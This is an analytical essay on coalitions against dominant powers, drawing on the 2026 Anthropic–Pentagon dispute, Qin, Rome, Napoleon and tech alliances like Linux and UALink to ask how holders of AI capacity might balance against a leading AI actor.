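The department has a serious case. Elected officials and courts are supposed to decide what an army may do, and a supplier that sets its own limits takes part of that decision away from them. Commanders also need to know that their software will work during an operation. According to Fortune (2026), an executive at Palantir, a defence software company, took an approach from Anthropic as disapproval of Claude's use in a military raid and told the Pentagon about it. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the department or raising concerns about them with its partners. The government later argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

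On 26 February, a day before the department's deadline, Amodei refused its demands, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to them (O'Brien, 2026). Birchtree's *Anthropic does the bare minimum, but these days that's impressive* (2026) quotes his list of the department's threats: to remove Anthropic from its systems, designate it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act to force it to drop its safeguards. Amodei considered the last two threats contradictory. PPC Land noted that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the government had never before applied the supply-chain label to an American company.

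The department was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of both companies responded with an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". The letter accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and continued, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Reece, 2026, *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*). The signatories wanted their leaders to "put aside their differences" and refuse the same two uses, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

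At an early count, nearly 50 OpenAI and 175 Google employees had signed the open letter. The Decoder also reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff had sent a separate letter to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean. By 10 March the open letter had nearly 900 signatures, and employees of rival companies had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Fortune (2026) called this an unusual show of solidarity. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left over the controversy.

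The companies' leaders did not stay united. Altman had said publicly that OpenAI would also refuse to let its models be used in autonomous weapons. But Hvylya, citing The Atlantic, reported that he was already negotiating with the Pentagon, and that OpenAI announced an agreement hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* describes other laboratories pursuing or expanding defence deals at the time.

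The department carried out its threat to designate Anthropic. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the company acknowledged a letter of 4 March confirming the designation and promised to challenge it in court. Amodei argued that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, and so did not affect the vast majority of customers.

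The courts have since reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

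The dispute is evidence of how competing AI companies behave when a powerful buyer pressures them, but it does not prove that the government was seeking domination. Large customers often insist on their own terms, and this one had to defend its conduct in court, where one ruling went against it.

The developers were like a coalition that needs all three of its members. A joint refusal could deny the department a frontier model only if every capable developer took part, so one developer's agreement with the department was enough to defeat it. The developers also had weaker reasons to hold together than A, B and C, because a competitor's refusal makes the contract more valuable to whoever accepts it. Relations between their leaders were poor. Fortune reported that Amodei had accused Altman of "dictator-style praise to Trump".

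The open letter gave employees common knowledge of each other's views, but their employers decide whether to sign defence contracts. The letter also imposed no penalty on a company that made a separate deal. A binding agreement among the companies might have imposed one, although American antitrust law can treat an agreement by competitors not to deal with a customer as an illegal boycott.

Anthropic's refusal shows that a company may hold out even when its rivals don't. But the designation probably made it harder for the next company to refuse. The argument that the appeals court accepted could also apply to Anthropic's rivals, because any developer that trains and updates its own models can influence them.

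## Failed balancing against Qin and Rome

For more than a century the Chinese state of Qin bribed, cheated and fought its rivals, usually one at a time, and by 221 BC it had conquered them all. Qin lay in the west and had six large rivals. Zhao, Wei and Han occupied the middle of the system, with Yan to their north, Chu to their south and Qi to their east.

Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) examines why similar competition between states ended in a single empire in China but not in Europe between 1495 and 1815. (Hui also wrote the China chapter in the eight-case study by Kaufman and colleagues.) Qin's rivals had plenty of experience in stopping a state that wanted to dominate the rest, because balancing had worked in China for more than three centuries before Qin's rise. For example, an alliance led by Qi checked Chu in 656 BC, and Qi defeated Wei twice in the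 fourth century BC when Wei tried to subjugate its neighbours.

### How Qin became the strongest state

In the early fourth century BC Qin was weaker than the other great powers and had recently lost important land to Wei. From 356 BC it introduced reforms that copied earlier ones, especially Wei's, but went further. It appointed officials on merit and built an administration that reached individual households. It gave land to every registered man, taxed almost everything he produced above subsistence, and conscripted him. Soldiers who won battles received land and honours, while deserters faced torture or death. Hui considers these reforms the most important cause of Qin's success, because a state that can tax and conscript its own people efficiently can do the same to those it conquers.

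Long campaigns were expensive, and most of Qin's rivals were far away. Qin therefore took land near its border first, then used it as a base for the next attack.

Before the reforms, from 656 to 357 BC, Qin started only 11 of the 161 wars involving at least one great power. From 356 to 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 such wars and won 47 of the 51. Hui counts only eight allied responses to those 51 wars. Qin defeated or dissolved five of these alliances, and the other three beat Qin but not decisively enough to stop it. The six rivals also fought one another in 27 of the 95 wars, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting another.

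Qin's success rate partly reflects its choice of when to fight, since a state that starts a war can pick a weak or distracted opponent. Qin won three of the five wars in which it was the target. But it was able to choose when to fight because its rivals were disunited.

### The decisive moves

In 312 BC the two strongest states, Qi and Chu, were allies. Qin's king offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory to leave the alliance (a *li* was about half a kilometre). Chu left, and Qin handed over 6 *li*. The furious king of Chu attacked Qin twice without proper planning, while Qi did not intervene, and lost 600 *li* and two cities. In the bargaining model of side payments, a leader can buy off a coalition for almost nothing but delivers what it promised, whereas Qin delivered only 1% of the territory it had offered.

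Other governments had good reason to worry more about Qi than about Qin at the time. Qi had been the leading state since defeating Wei in 341 BC, and Qin caught up with it only in 288. Four years later Qin joined Han, Zhao, Wei and Yan in an attack that nearly destroyed Qi. This was effective balancing against a state that had been seizing its neighbours' land, but it also removed the rival best able to lead a coalition against Qin. AI holders could make a similar mistake by helping the second-strongest developer bring down the strongest.

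After 284 BC, Qin was clearly the main threat. Yet when Qin asked Zhao for peace in 279 so that it could invade Chu without being attacked from behind, Zhao agreed. Chu lost the western half of its territory. Qin attacked Zhao in 262, failed to break its army for two years, and then bribed senior officials to have Zhao's capable commander dismissed. Zhao suffered a crushing defeat in 260.

By the end of the war in 257 BC, Qin held about half the territory in the system, and the other six states combined no longer matched its strength. This was 99 years after the reforms began, so a slow rise does not guarantee that rivals will respond in time.

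Hui warns against treating 257 BC as the moment when Qin's victory became certain. In 247 the only anti-Qin alliance with a unified command, five armies under a general from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. Unified command had solved the problem of coordinating the armies, but it also let Qin break up the alliance by corrupting a few people in one capital.

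No effective alliance followed. From 236 BC Qin switched to rapid conquest, and again used bribes to keep the remaining states from helping each other. It conquered Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and finally Qi in 221.

Qin's rivals had made some reforms to strengthen themselves while Qin was first rising. But by 284 BC, when Qin became the obvious threat, all of them except Zhao had suffered severe defeats, and weakened states find it harder to reform. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers so that the losers could not rebuild their armies. Han and Wei became so demoralised that they gave up territory without fighting.

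### Coalitions that formed but did not last

The six states did try to resist Qin together. Qi Haixia lists their coalitions in *Balancing in Ancient China* and judges half of them successful, one more coalition than Hui does.

| Date (BC) | Members of the coalition against Qin | Absent | Outcome according to Qi Haixia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 318 | Wei, Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu (the last two sent no troops) | Qi | Unsuccessful |
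| 298–296 | Qi, Han, Wei | Zhao, Chu, Yan | Successful |
| 294–286 | Han, Wei | Qi, Zhao, Chu, Yan | Unsuccessful |
| 287 | Qi, Han, Zhao, Wei, Yan | Chu | Successful |
| 274 | Qi, Wei | Han, Zhao, Yan, Chu | Unsuccessful |
| 259–257 | Chu, Wei, Zhao | Han, Yan, Qi | Successful |
| 247 | Wei, Chu, Han, Yan, Zhao | Qi | Successful |
| 241 | Chu, Zhao, Wei, Han, Yan | Qi | Unsuccessful |

Qi and Chu, the two strongest rivals when the first of these coalitions formed, never belonged to the same one. After its near-destruction in 284 BC, Qi appears in only one more coalition, in 274.

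Qi Haixia concludes that Qin succeeded by avoiding catastrophic coalitions, though it could not avoid all coalitions. Four of the eight coalitions against Qin had five members, so size alone did not make a coalition catastrophic. None of them attacked Qin with the determination that the five states showed against Qi in 284. She attributes this to states' willingness to let a rival take cities from a major power, but not annex all of it. Wei and Qi broke this rule, while Qin mostly took land piece by piece until it was too strong to stop.

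Her explanation is plausible, but her evidence for it is thin. She compares eleven coalitions: the eight against Qin, two against Wei and one against Qi. In her coding, coalitions succeeded in four of the five cases where the target had violently annexed a large state, and in three of the other six. If annexation made no difference, a gap at least this favourable to her theory would arise by chance about 35% of the time.

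Alliances between these states were also short-lived. Hu (2015), in *A Quantitative Study of Alliance Structures in the Warring States*, reconstructed who was allied with whom in each of the 233 years from 453 to 221 BC. The most common arrangement, with 146 observations, was no alliance. In 323 BC alone, an alliance of Qi, Han and Wei gave way to one of Qin, Qi and Chu. Han, Wei, Yan and Zhao formed their own in response, and by the end of the year no alliance remained.

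### Rome's allies

Rome also faced coalitions early in its rise. In 295 BC it defeated a combined army of Samnites, Etruscans and Gauls at Sentinum, and by 264 it controlled Italy south of the Apennines. It forced or persuaded most of the peninsula's other states to become its allies. These allies gave up control of their foreign policy and supplied soldiers for Rome's wars, and Rome gradually granted some of them citizenship.

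Each state that Rome absorbed therefore added men to the army that fought the next one. The historian Polybius wrote that in 225 BC Rome and its allies could call on more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry. ACOUP's *Collections* (2021) argues that Rome's treatment of other Italians as citizens and allies is essential to understanding how one Italian city came to dominate the Mediterranean. Deudney's *'A Republic for Expansion'* (2007) relates Rome's empire to its constitution. Its title recalls the ideas of Machiavelli, who had noticed that Rome took partners but always kept command for itself.

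The Carthaginian general Hannibal spent some fifteen years in Italy trying to break up this system by encouraging Rome's allies to desert. Several in the south did, and Rome punished them savagely, but most of the allies stayed loyal. Rome could replace the armies Hannibal destroyed, and it won the war in 201 BC.

### The Greek states ask for help

That autumn, envoys from Egypt, Rhodes, Athens and Pergamum arrived in Rome. Eckstein describes their mission in *The Diplomacy of Intervention in the Middle Republic* (2009). Egypt had been one of three great powers in the Greek world, but it was struggling to contain a rebellion and its king was a small child. Philip V of Macedon and Antiochus III, who ruled the Seleucid empire in western Asia, had agreed to destroy the Egyptian regime and take its resources. The four governments wanted Rome to stop the two kings.

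The four governments had little reason to trust Rome. A few years earlier, Egypt, Rhodes and Athens had tried to mediate in a war that Rome preferred to keep going, and a Rhodian envoy had publicly denounced Roman conduct. Eckstein thinks the four understood that Rome might end up dominating them but preferred this to domination by Philip or Antiochus, who were also much closer.

Rome hesitated too. Census figures suggest that it had lost about a third of its male citizens available for service since the 220s. When the Senate proposed an ultimatum to Philip, backed by the threat of war, the citizens' assembly overwhelmingly rejected it. The consul Publius Sulpicius Galba then argued that Romans could fight Philip in Macedonia now or in Italy later, and a second vote went the Senate's way. (The historian Livy composed the surviving version of this speech two centuries afterwards.)

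The Greek states had balanced against their nearest threats, as Walt's theory predicts, and it worked in the short term. Rome defeated Philip in 197 BC. It then fought Antiochus, with help from Pergamum, Rhodes and even Philip, and imposed terms on him in 188. By then no power in the Greek world could stand up to Rome. It abolished the Macedonian monarchy after winning another war in 168, and took back much of the territory it had given Rhodes, which had tried to mediate instead of taking Rome's side. In 146 it destroyed Carthage and Corinth, a leading city of Rome's former ally, the Achaean League.

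Rome's opponents fought it one after another, and several had helped it defeat the previous one. A middle power that makes the "Vassal's Wager" similarly risks helping a stronger power that later turns on it.

Historians disagree about whether Rome was unusually dangerous. William Harris argued in 1979 that Roman society was extraordinarily aggressive and fought for empire. Eckstein thinks Rome was warlike but so were its rivals. *Rome Enters the Greek East* (2013), a review of Eckstein's book of the same name, reports that Harris's supporters criticised Eckstein for applying a modern theory of international relations to ancient states without properly answering the theory's critics. If Harris is right, the Greeks chose their protector badly, but if Eckstein is right, choosing more carefully might not have saved them, because most states would have taken the opportunities Rome had.

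### Why Napoleon failed

In 1810 Napoleon ruled or had alliances with most of Europe, but one coalition defeated him in 1814 and another in 1815. Hui attributes the difference from China partly to how European kings with similar ambitions had raised armies and money in the preceding centuries. They had hired mercenaries, taken out unsustainable loans and sold public offices. These methods produced quick results but weakened their governments, so even the strongest kingdoms seldom kept what they conquered.

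The French Revolution replaced many of these practices with conscription, national taxation and promotion by merit, much as Qin had done. But the changes were so sudden and radical that they alarmed the rest of Europe. Qin had improved on familiar policies and did not look especially threatening for decades.

Napoleon also depended on his allies' soldiers, who made up half of the 600,000 men he mobilised against Russia in 1812. Qin raised an army of the same reported size against Chu in the 220s BC from its own population, although France alone may have had more people than all seven Chinese states combined. Since Napoleon needed the states he defeated as allies, he could not slaughter their armies as Qin had. Prussia and Austria rebuilt their armies and turned on him. He also found conquered countries harder to govern, because their administrations were less developed than those Qin took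 over.

Britain's system of public borrowing gave it enough money to pay other states to fight France and to tempt French allies away. Britain was like the large member of Olson's group that bears most of the cost, but it also subsidised the smaller members. Qi Haixia argues that no Chinese state did this. The state of Qi was the most similar to Britain, powerful and on the edge of the continent, but it mostly stayed neutral after 284 BC.

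Some scholars doubt that balancing caused Napoleon's defeat. They point out that states often joined him or stayed out of the way, and that he ruined himself by expanding too far. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and allies, so the important question is how well they plan the order of those attacks. She thinks Napoleon lost because his methods were weaker than Qin's and he faced stronger resistance.

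### Problems with the comparison

Hindsight makes the mistakes of Qin's rivals look more foolish than they were. Before 288 BC they were watching a state stronger than Qin, and balancing might have succeeded if the king of Wei had kept his general in 247 BC. Hindsight may also affect how Hui classifies policies. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, whom Qi Haixia quotes, objected that early Chinese states also adopted self-defeating measures, and questioned whether Europe's methods had made its states less powerful.

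Hui's comparison has only two outcomes and at least half a dozen possible causes, so it cannot show which causes were necessary. Jørgen Møller, for example, attributes the difference mainly to the strength of Europe's privileged classes, who could restrict their rulers. If he is right, institutions in an AI leader's own country may protect against it better than a foreign coalition would.

The ancient sources add uncertainty. Hu relies mainly on Sima Qian, who was born several decades after Qin conquered its last rival and wrote under the dynasty that replaced it. Stories about Qin's treachery suited that dynasty, and the reported sizes of armies and territories may be badly wrong. For Rome, Polybius's account of what happened when the Greek envoys arrived is lost, so Eckstein reconstructs their warnings from later passages and other writers. Some historians have argued that the envoys exaggerated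 or invented the pact between the two kings, but Eckstein thinks newer inscriptions prove it was real.

These problems make it hard to estimate how often balancing fails. They matter much less for the narrower conclusion that balancing can fail even when the threatened states have experience, many opportunities and, for a long time, more combined strength than their opponent.

### What would have to recur with AI

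An AI leader could more easily repeat Qin's success if its rivals had several powers to fear. This is already partly true, since governments worry about both the United States and China, and developers worry about one another. A coalition might direct its efforts against whichever power looks most dangerous at the moment.

Each victory would also have to make the leader stronger. Qin drew taxes and soldiers from conquered land, and Rome drew soldiers from its allies. A leading AI company that acquired a rival's data centres and researchers would gain similarly. Winning a customer adds less, because the customer can usually still use its own computers against the leader.

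Qin could also do without its rivals' help, which no AI leader can do in 2026. American developers rely on foreign suppliers and have some of their data centres abroad, so they resemble Napoleon more than Qin. In the example of the twelve holders, suppose a quarter of the leader's 40 units of computing capacity is in data centres in the coalition's three states. If those states seized the data centres and could run them, the balance would shift from 60 against 40 to 70 against 30. A leader with all its data centres at home and its own chip supply would not have this weakness.

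A defeat would also be permanent only if the losers could not catch up. Qin's rivals could not rebuild their armies fast enough, whereas AI developers have so far copied each other's advances within months. If that continued, a failed coalition might get a second chance, unless the leader could prevent copying by keeping its models secret or disabling its rivals' systems.

Finally, the coalition would have to lack a wealthy member willing to pay the others to resist, as Britain paid Napoleon's opponents. A superpower that feared the leader might do this, but the Greek states' experience suggests that it could become the next threat. The safest backer would be one that needed the other holders' chips or data centres, because those holders could abandon it if it became a threat, as Napoleon's allies abandoned him.

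## Company and open-source alliances against dominant platforms

Companies also form coalitions against a dominant rival, usually by paying for a shared product that any of them can use instead of the leader's. The companies' survival is seldom at stake, but there are many such alliances, some recent, and several now oppose Nvidia, the AI industry's most important chip supplier.

### Why rivals share the cost

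Suppose a customer will pay at most $1,000 for a working server, and the dominant operating system costs $300. The manufacturer can charge at most $700 for the machine. If a free operating system works equally well, the manufacturer can charge up to $1,000. Competition will pass much of the saving on to customers, but a manufacturer that keeps $50 per server and sells a million servers a year gains $50 million annually.

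Economists call products that people use together *complements*. When one becomes cheaper, demand for the other rises. The software writer Joel Spolsky pointed out in 2002 that this gives companies a reason to make their products' complements as cheap as possible, even by giving them away.

If the free operating system costs $120 million a year to develop, a manufacturer selling a million servers would lose money by funding it alone. Three such manufacturers could split the cost and net $10 million each. A manufacturer selling three million servers would gain $150 million before costs and could fund the whole system itself, like the large stakeholder in Olson's theory.

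Each partner still risks another taking over the shared product and charging for it. An *open-source licence* reduces this risk by letting anyone use, change and redistribute the code. The licence of the Linux operating system also requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms. Some licences allow private versions, but unhappy partners can always continue developing the last public version, a practice called *forking*.

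Companies that contribute nothing can use the code too. Contributors tolerate this partly because they get extra benefits, such as software that runs especially well on their own hardware.

Besides a licence, a successful alliance needs a product that customers can use now and at least one member with enough at stake to keep paying when the others lose interest. Members also hesitate to rely on a product if a competitor makes all the decisions about it, so they usually want a neutral organisation to govern it.

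### Linux and Android

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version of Linux in 1991. Volunteers and small companies improved it for nine years before IBM announced in 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. IBM earned its money from servers, business software and consulting, and it competed with Microsoft's Windows and with Sun Microsystems' version of Unix, an older operating system. IBM, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and others also funded a neutral laboratory for Linux development, which became part of the Linux Foundation in 2007.

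IBM also bore legal risks for the alliance. A company called SCO sued IBM in 2003, alleging that IBM had put Unix code into Linux, and the two did not settle until 2021.

Linux now runs most cloud servers, and since 2017 it has run all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers. Microsoft's chief executive called Linux a cancer in 2001, but the company joined the Linux Foundation in 2016. Windows still dominates desktop computers, where no company of IBM's size had a similar reason to pay for an alternative.

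Google announced the Open Handset Alliance in November 2007, a few months after Apple began selling the iPhone. Its 34 founding members included the phone makers Samsung, HTC and Motorola, the chip company Qualcomm and the network operator T-Mobile. Google had bought the start-up behind the Android operating system in 2005 and led Android's development. It offered Android to phone makers for free so that people would use its search engine and see its advertisements on their phones. Google's former chief executive later testified that the company had also worried that Microsoft would dominate mobile software.

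By late 2013 about four-fifths of new smartphones ran Android. Apple remained very profitable, but it could not control the market.

Google could restrict what phone makers did with Android, even though the code was open, because it owned the app store that customers expected. To install the store, phone makers had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. In 2012 the manufacturer Acer cancelled the launch of a phone with an operating system from the Chinese company Alibaba after Google objected. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 for these and other restrictions, and an EU court reduced the fine to €4.125 billion in 2022. The phone makers had escaped one dominant platform by helping to create another, as the Greek states had helped make Rome dominant by asking for its help.

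### Unix, OpenStack and Gaia-X

In 1987 AT&T, which owned Unix, agreed to develop its next version with Sun. Other companies that sold Unix computers feared this would give Sun an unfair advantage. In May 1988 IBM, HP, Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and four others set up the Open Software Foundation, with about $90 million, to develop their own version of Unix. AT&T, Sun and their supporters responded with a rival consortium, Unix International.

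The foundation produced an operating system, but DEC was the only large sponsor to fully adopt it. IBM and HP kept selling their own versions of Unix, which made it harder for their customers to switch to another vendor. Like Qin's rivals, the two camps spent years opposing each other while another threat, Microsoft, grew. They agreed to cooperate in 1993, the year Microsoft released Windows NT, its operating system for business computers.

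The hosting company Rackspace and NASA released OpenStack, free software for running a cloud service, in July 2010, four years after Amazon launched its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A neutral foundation took over the project in 2012, with IBM, HP, AT&T and the Linux company Red Hat among its main members. In May 2014 HP promised to invest more than $1 billion over two years in cloud products based on OpenStack. By October 2015 HP had decided to close its public cloud, and Rackspace had begun selling support for AWS.

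Telephone companies and research centres still use OpenStack to run their own clouds, but AWS remains the largest cloud provider, with roughly 30% of the world market. AWS customers paid mainly for data centres and the staff who ran them, which OpenStack's members could not share by publishing code.

Gaia-X began as a Franco-German plan to make Europe less dependent on American and Chinese cloud companies. The two governments presented it in June 2020 with 22 founding companies and organisations. It set out to write common rules that would let customers combine services from different providers, not to build a cloud itself. It then admitted Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei as members, although only European companies could sit on its board. Scaleway, a French cloud company that had helped to found Gaia-X, left in November 2021 in protest at the influence of the large foreign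 providers.

The market researcher Synergy estimates that European companies' share of Europe's cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and has since stayed at about that level. Much of the decline came before Gaia-X could have had any effect. Some companies have used its rules to share data, for example in the car industry, but there is little sign that the rules have increased European providers' market share.

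### UALink and Nvidia's response

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Nvidia sells the leading AI chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs), and NVLink, which connects the chips inside a rack. It also controls CUDA, the software most developers use to program its GPUs. Rivals have formed alliances against both NVLink and CUDA.

AMD, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Meta and Microsoft founded the group behind Ultra Accelerator Link (UALink), an open alternative to NVLink, in May 2024. When it became a formal consortium that October, its board included AWS and the chip company Astera Labs, but not Broadcom, according to the UALink Consortium. Alibaba, Apple and Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, joined the board in January 2025.

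The economics resemble those of Linux. AMD can sell more AI chips if customers have a cheap way to connect them, and cloud companies want to pay less for their data centres. The UALink Consortium published its first specification in April 2025. Tom's Hardware's *UALink has Nvidia's NVLink in the crosshairs* explained that the specification would let companies build systems like Nvidia's at lower cost. It allowed up to 1,024 connected chips, while Nvidia's racks at the time held 72. By the end of 2025 the consortium had more than 115 members, but they were still turning the specification into products, according to Bowman's *UALink Consortium in 2025*.

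In May 2025, a month after UALink's specification appeared, Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own chips to NVLink. Tom's Hardware's *Why Nvidia just poured $2 billion into AI ASIC competitor Marvell* reports that every system must contain at least one Nvidia product and that Nvidia decides who gets a licence. A cloud company that uses NVLink Fusion to replace Nvidia's GPUs with its own chips therefore still pays Nvidia for every rack.

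Several companies that had worked on UALink accepted.

| Company | Role in UALink | Dealings with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Astera Labs | Board member | NVLink Fusion partner from May 2025 |
| Synopsys | Board member | NVLink Fusion partner from May 2025; $2 billion investment from Nvidia in December 2025 |
| AWS | Board member | Announced in December 2025 that its own AI chips would support NVLink Fusion |
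| Intel | Founder and board member | $5 billion investment from Nvidia, completed in December 2025; joint products using NVLink |
| Marvell | Contributor to the specification | NVLink Fusion partner from May 2025; $2 billion investment from Nvidia in March 2026 |

Four of the twelve companies on UALink's board in early 2025 have agreements to use NVLink or help others use it. According to Nvidia, AWS will start using NVLink with Trainium4, the next generation of its AI chips. Amazon also plans to install two million more Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028.

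Marvell helps cloud companies design chips that reduce their need for Nvidia's. AWS is its largest customer for such chips, and Microsoft also works with it. Nvidia has since made a similar deal with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company that competes with Marvell. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership* (2026) notes that Nvidia regularly buys stakes in its technical partners.

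Splitting an alliance may not be the main purpose of these deals, though they look like the selective rewards that states use to do so. The partners get access to technology that already works, and Nvidia gets new customers for it. Marvell also kept developing UALink switches, the devices that route data between chips, for some months after it took Nvidia's money.

*UALink adopters drop the technology as Marvell cancels native UALink switches* (Shilov, 2026) reported that Marvell cancelled those switches in early December 2026. The company will focus on products based on Ethernet, the standard that has connected ordinary computer networks for decades. Its chief executive told investors that "Ethernet always wins" and did not attribute the decision to the deal with Nvidia.

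Marvell's decision is bad for UALink, but NVLink still has open competition. AMD's Helios racks carry UALink's protocol over Ethernet switches, according to SemiAnalysis' *UALink*. In October 2026 the network company Arista announced Ethernet designs for AI racks, with AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Qualcomm as partners (Cooney, 2026, *Arista steps up its Ethernet challenge to Nvidia’s AI scale-up networking fabric*). Like Linux in 2000, Ethernet has the advantage that many companies already make it and know how to use it.

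Tom's Hardware reported that as of spring 2026, nobody had shipped UALink in production hardware. Nvidia has faced stronger competition from chips that large customers design for themselves, such as Google's, than from UALink. The research firm Counterpoint expects shipments of custom AI chips for servers to triple between 2024 and 2027. Cloud companies pay for these chips without waiting for an alliance because each expects its own chips to save it enough money.

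### Software and shared models

The Unified Acceleration (UXL) Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, started in September 2023. It develops open software, based on work by Intel, that lets programmers write code for several companies' chips instead of only Nvidia's. Its founders included Intel, Arm, Fujitsu, Google Cloud, Qualcomm and Samsung. All of these except Google Cloud now also have agreements to work with Nvidia's NVLink.

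UXL has not displaced CUDA. A programmer who switches to UXL's software gives up years of well-tested CUDA code. CUDA's opponents are also divided. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, promotes its own open software, and Google has separate tools for its chips. The Unix companies made a similar mistake when they divided in 1988.

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 to promote open AI development. More than 50 companies, universities and research organisations joined them at launch, including AMD, Intel, Oracle and the European physics laboratory CERN. The alliance has worked on shared tools, data and safety tests, while IBM and Meta have continued to develop separate models. It may make open AI easier to use, but it has not given its members a joint alternative to the leading closed models.

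Most *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained model for others to run, are each made by a single company. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg compared Llama with Linux. But Llama depended on Meta, and in July 2025 he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. Users can't make Meta publish new models, though they can keep the ones they already have.

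More than 1,000 researchers jointly developed BLOOM, a language model released in July 2022, using a French public supercomputer. It had slightly more parameters than GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, but performed worse on many tests. Few businesses adopted it, and no participant had a strong commercial reason to keep improving it.

In July 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open models handled 13% of large companies' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. (Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which sells closed models.) Open models can also help a market leader. Nvidia, for example, publishes its Nemotron models. People need chips to run them, so Nvidia gains from cheap models for the same reason that IBM gained from cheap operating systems.

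A government that wants more independence may also end up using Nvidia's technology. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that the South Korean company Rebellions would connect its AI chips through NVLink Fusion, as part of a "sovereign AI" project backed by the country's science ministry. The project makes South Korea less dependent on Nvidia's GPUs, but it still relies on Nvidia's technology to connect the chips.

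### Why some alliances won

Linux and Android each had a company that stood to gain a great deal from the project's success and was willing to keep funding it. Both also reached customers as working products before the leader became too strong to challenge. The number of members seems to have mattered much less, which fits Marwell and Oliver's view that a few committed participants can start a collective effort. UALink, for example, attracted over a hundred members without producing a widely available product.

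Neutral governance did not decide whether an alliance beat the market leader. Android won most of the smartphone market under Google's control, while OpenStack lost to Amazon in cloud computing despite having a neutral foundation. But neutrality probably affects who holds power after an alliance wins, since no company gained the power over Linux users that Google gained over phone makers.

These are well-known cases and not a random sample, so they can't show how often such alliances succeed. The effects of a good product and a committed sponsor are also hard to separate, because the sponsor's money often improves the product.

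An alliance can also help its members without winning customers. Nvidia may have opened NVLink partly because it feared UALink, although the timing alone can't prove this. If that was a reason, AWS gained from supporting UALink even if it never uses the technology. Members that join mainly to get a better offer from the leader are likely to leave once they get one, which weakens the alliance for the rest.

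### Market share and coercion

Nvidia wants to sell to its customers, and there is no evidence that it wants to rule them. They can safely buy from it while funding a competitor. An aspiring dominant actor could make customers choose between it and a competitor, as Google did on a small scale when it objected to Acer's phone. Such an actor could also go beyond commercial penalties by disabling a rival's systems, seizing its assets or having its managers arrested.

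Partial success is worth much less against an aspiring dominant actor than against a dominant commercial platform. A cloud company with 15% of the market can make a profit for years, but in the example of the twelve holders, a coalition with eight of the nine members it needs may lose everything.

Market competition also usually gives an alliance more time. Linux took nine years to attract a billion-dollar investment from IBM, and Android took about six years to reach four-fifths of new phones. The leader in the example could match all twelve holders within one year. Courts and regulators can also correct some commercial abuses after the fact, as the European Commission tried to do with Google, but an actor that controls the government would not have to obey them.

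Coercion might also make companies more loyal to each other. AWS loses little if UALink fails, because it can buy from Nvidia. A company that expected the leader to take over its business would have a much stronger reason to keep funding an alternative, if it believed the alternative could work.

Products that companies have already built for profit could help people resist an aspiring dominant actor. Such an actor can't easily take back Linux or an open-weight model from everyone who has a copy. But the people using them would still need chips, electricity and data centres, and a licence can't guarantee access to those.

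## Dependence on a dominant AI provider

An AI holder that gets its chips, computing or models from the leader could lose them as soon as it resists. Seven of the twelve holders in the example rent part of their AI from the leader, so the leader could seriously harm them just by closing their accounts.

### Power from trade and from networks

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country that can stop trading with another has power over it, and that power is greater the more the other country gains from the trade and the harder the trade is to replace. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but less than 2% of Germany's was with Bulgaria, so only Bulgaria would have suffered badly if either country had ended the trade.

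Hirschman added that trade creates groups inside the dependent country, such as exporters, that press their government to stay on good terms with the stronger country. Companies that had built their products on a leader's AI would have the same reason to lobby against a boycott.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines networks instead of pairs of countries. Many global networks run through a few hubs. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub against others if it has effective legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home. The state can then watch what passes through the hub (the *panopticon effect*) or shut others out of it (the *chokepoint effect*).

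Governments have used SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments, both to gather information and to cut off banks. As Lawfare recounts, the United States used SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to find organisations funding terrorists. In 2012 the United States and Europe made SWIFT cut off Iranian banks.

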